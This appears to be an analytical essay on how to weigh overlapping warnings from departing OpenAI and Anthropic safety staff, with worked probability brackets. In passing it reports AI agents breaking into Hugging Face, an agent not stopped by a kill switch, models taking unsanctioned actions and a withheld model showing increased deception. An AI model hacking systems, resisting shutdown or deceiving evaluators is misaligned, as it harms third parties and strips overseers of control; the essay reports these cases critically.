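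In his three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. His essay, published on 3 October, criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. In an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wanted the kind of redundancy that airports and nuclear plants have, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. He also told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that OpenAI had gone on training and deploying the models it warned about, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos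 pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026).

The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Anthropic did not comment on Coxon at first, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the company had also recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

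Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, in the same reply where he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees worry the most. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) described the two men as confirming some of Coxon's assertions.

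The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed published their joint letter on 8 October. In November, unnamed staff told Axios that many colleagues thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release.

### Four claims to count separately

The seven named insiders and two dozen unnamed sources agree on rather little because they are talking about different things, so adding them up would overstate their agreement.

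| Claim | Named speakers | First-hand basis | Likely shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety culture is poor | Robinson, Coxon, the three dismissed researchers | Robinson's 12 launches, Coxon's years in model training, the researchers' own work | The Hugging Face incident, and colleagues they have in common |
| Anthropic acts irresponsibly | Coxon | Four months at the company | None, as he is the only speaker |
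| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | Their own beliefs and what colleagues tell them | Conversations inside Anthropic |
| Advanced AI may cause extinction | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks | None for the outcome itself | Published arguments, one research community, the behaviour of current models |

Hubinger backed Coxon only on the third and fourth claims, although the Hindustan Times article says he backed Coxon's stance. On the second, he came closer to contradicting Coxon, since he wrote that Anthropic was doing its best. Even on the third, he did not confirm Coxon's date, the end of the decade (2030), because his own estimate runs to 2036.

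Coxon's case against Anthropic is also unusual because he reports no misconduct, as his interview with Mills made clear. He objects to the company taking part in the race at all, and Anthropic doesn't deny that it does. Amodei and Coxon had both signed a statement calling for a way to slow AI down. They disagree about whether it is right to build something dangerous because a rival might build it less carefully. That is mostly a moral question, so more witnesses from Anthropic wouldn't settle it.

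Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower". According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he thinks he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. This makes him a good source for the third claim, since he heard those conversations. It also means people inside the labs learned very little from his thread.

### A shared trigger and shared evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the attack became public. Coxon, who worked for a rival, cited it in his thread as a warning shot, and told Mills that recent incidents across the labs had made the danger evident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson also cited the attack, along with a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Since both men also referred to other incidents, they may not be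 reporting just one event.

An event can influence witnesses in two ways. It is a shared trigger if it gives them a reason to speak now, and shared evidence if it is their reason for believing what they say.

Suppose two engineers have worked on different launches at the same lab, and the claim is that the lab regularly skips safety tests. In an ordinary month, each has a 10% chance of speaking out if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false, so each account has a likelihood ratio of 5. Then an accident at another company makes the news, and everyone becomes three times as likely to speak. The chances rise to 30% and 6%, but the ratio is still 5. Even if both engineers resign in the same week because of the accident, a reader who knows about it can still count them as two sources.

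A trigger can make each account weaker evidence without making the two accounts dependent. If the accident also frightens people who have nothing to report, it might add ten percentage points to both original chances. They would then be 20% and 12%, and their ratio would fall to 1.7.

Shared evidence is a bigger problem for counting independent accounts. If everything the engineers know about the lab comes from news of the accident, a reader who has seen the same news learns only how the engineers interpret it.

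One way to tell whether an event was a trigger or evidence is to remove it from the account and see what is left. Without Hugging Face and the kill switch, Robinson's account still has his experience of 12 launches and his firsthand observation that his team was too busy with the next release to change how the company worked. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* takes that observation from Business Insider. For Robinson, the incident was both a trigger and part of his evidence.

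The attack by OpenAI's agents can only have been a trigger for Coxon's view of OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for four months by early September, so he left OpenAI before the attack. His observations of attitudes there are therefore older, although the attack may have coloured his memory. He says he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, which suggests he already had doubts about OpenAI in the spring. The attack also doesn't show that Anthropic is careless. Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions too, but Coxon's verdict on the company was mainly about the race.

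People with very different outlooks can also share evidence. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the chance of extinction is too low to be worth discussing, and that life inside the labs distorts people's judgement. Yet he agrees that the labs don't watch their models closely enough. He bases this view partly on OpenAI's own review of the hacks, which showed that the company took weeks to learn of some of them. Lambert has added a sceptic's reading of a public document, which is useful, but he is not another witness to what happens inside OpenAI, even though his disagreement on extinction makes him look like an ideal second source for Robinson.

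### Help with publicity

Some supporters of faster AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his statements. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he had also given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted his thread. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about the thread in advance and asked them to amplify it, but calls this normal practice and not a political campaign. Robinson hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, and says the decision to speak was entirely his.

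Help of this kind affects when people speak and how many others hear them. Neither the hundred million views of Coxon's thread nor the help in spreading it made its evidence stronger or weaker. The help would reduce the number of independent accounts only if the advisers also supplied what the two men said. Coxon's concessions are better evidence against this than anyone's denial, because people campaigning against Anthropic would hardly have wanted him to tell reporters that its safety efforts were earnest and that he had seen no compromise.

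Shared ideas are harder to rule out. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI smarter than people, while he was still at school. He took note when Daniel Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI over safety. Joe Benton, who was on the British mathematics olympiad team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August and wrote that humanity might not survive the race. Coxon's memories of OpenAI don't come from these influences, but because of them his forecast and Benton's count for much less than two independent opinions.

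### Bracketing the answer

A reader who can't tell how much several accounts depend on each other can calculate the result twice, first treating them as one source and then as separate sources. The accounts are usually partly dependent, so the right result should lie between the two.

A reader might start by giving the claim that OpenAI's safety culture is poor a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The reader has three accounts, from Robinson, Coxon and the dismissed researchers, whose joint letter counts as one. Each account has a likelihood ratio of 3. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who knows OpenAI well might choose others.

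| How the reader counts the three accounts | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All one source | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two separate sources, the third a repeat | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three separate sources | 27 to 4 | 87% |

Whether the gap between 43% and 87% matters depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator would ask OpenAI for its testing records if it thought the claim at least 30% likely, but would order the company to stop training only above 95%. At either 43% or 87%, it would ask for the records and let training continue, so it can decide without knowing who talked to whom.

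The third option is to require outside approval before each launch, which the regulator would do if the probability were above 60%. The lowest and highest estimates in the table fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the decision depends on how many of the accounts have separate sources. Two separate sources are enough to pass 60%, and the regulator doesn't have to work out how all three accounts are related.

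Coxon and Robinson are the easiest pair to check. They did different jobs, and Coxon left OpenAI months before Robinson. If Coxon sent a friend a message in the spring complaining about attitudes at OpenAI, neither the Hugging Face attack nor Robinson's essay can have given him the idea. The regulator would still want to ask whether the two had talked while they were colleagues. If they hadn't, the probability is at least 69%, and it no longer matters much whether the dismissed researchers are a third source.

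If the threshold were 75%, the researchers' accounts would matter. Robinson's essay came out five days before their letter, so he can't have taken anything from it, but they could have read his essay or talked to him at work. The regulator would have to ask each of them which launches or decisions they had in mind. Their accounts would be far more useful if the three people described different launches than if they all described the same bad week in July.

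The bracket reflects only uncertainty about how much the accounts depend on one another. It doesn't correct for a badly chosen starting probability. From even odds, the same three accounts would give 75% to 96%. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the whole community is alarmist, so a reader who suspects this should lower the ratio for each account before doing the calculation.

Only one speaker claims that Anthropic acts irresponsibly, so both ends of the bracket are 43% with the same illustrative numbers. That is too high if "irresponsibly" means that Anthropic has already cut corners. Coxon had every reason to mention an example but said he had seen none, which counts slightly against the claim.

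The bracket for extinction is narrow for a different reason. Nobody has seen the outcome, and the arguments look much the same whether or not it is coming, so a worried safety researcher would warn of it almost as often either way. Suppose the chance of a warning is 90% if extinction is coming and 80% if it isn't, which gives one warning a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. For a reader who starts at that figure, one warning raises it to 5.6% and three separate warnings raise it to 7%. Hardly any decision would depend on the difference, so whether Coxon coordinated with anyone is nearly irrelevant to whether he is right about extinction.

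Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Lambert's of almost nothing also differ because they disagree about what happens when AI does AI research, not because they have observed different outcomes. Hubinger fears that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow it down. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research at the labs would therefore help a reader more than another insider's percentage.

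### What has come out since

The claim about OpenAI now has some support that doesn't depend on departing staff. METR's review in October found gaps in how the company monitored its own agents, which fits Robinson's complaint about a lack of rigour. OpenAI's reply also has support. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that on 28 September the company cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. This counts against the broadest version of what Robinson told Klein, since OpenAI did not deploy the model. He could answer that the company had still trained it, and that catching a problem at the last step is not the redundancy he asked for. The monitoring gaps and the cancelled release are compatible, and "broken" remains his judgement of how they balance.

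Coxon's forecast that competition will make Anthropic skip steps is still unresolved. In November the company said it might slow down even if doing so hurt it, but it has no record yet of keeping that promise. That month's anonymous reports of models too dangerous to release don't settle the matter either, because a responsible lab would also withhold such a model.

His claim about what people in the industry believe has held up best. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names while their employer was preparing to go public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that perhaps nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast. He also signed the statement about slowing AI down.

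Readers will need much longer to learn whether that fear is justified. But Coxon gave one early date, telling the *Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If things are still under control then, readers should trust his sense of timing less, but they will have learned little about Hubinger's estimate, which extends nine years further.
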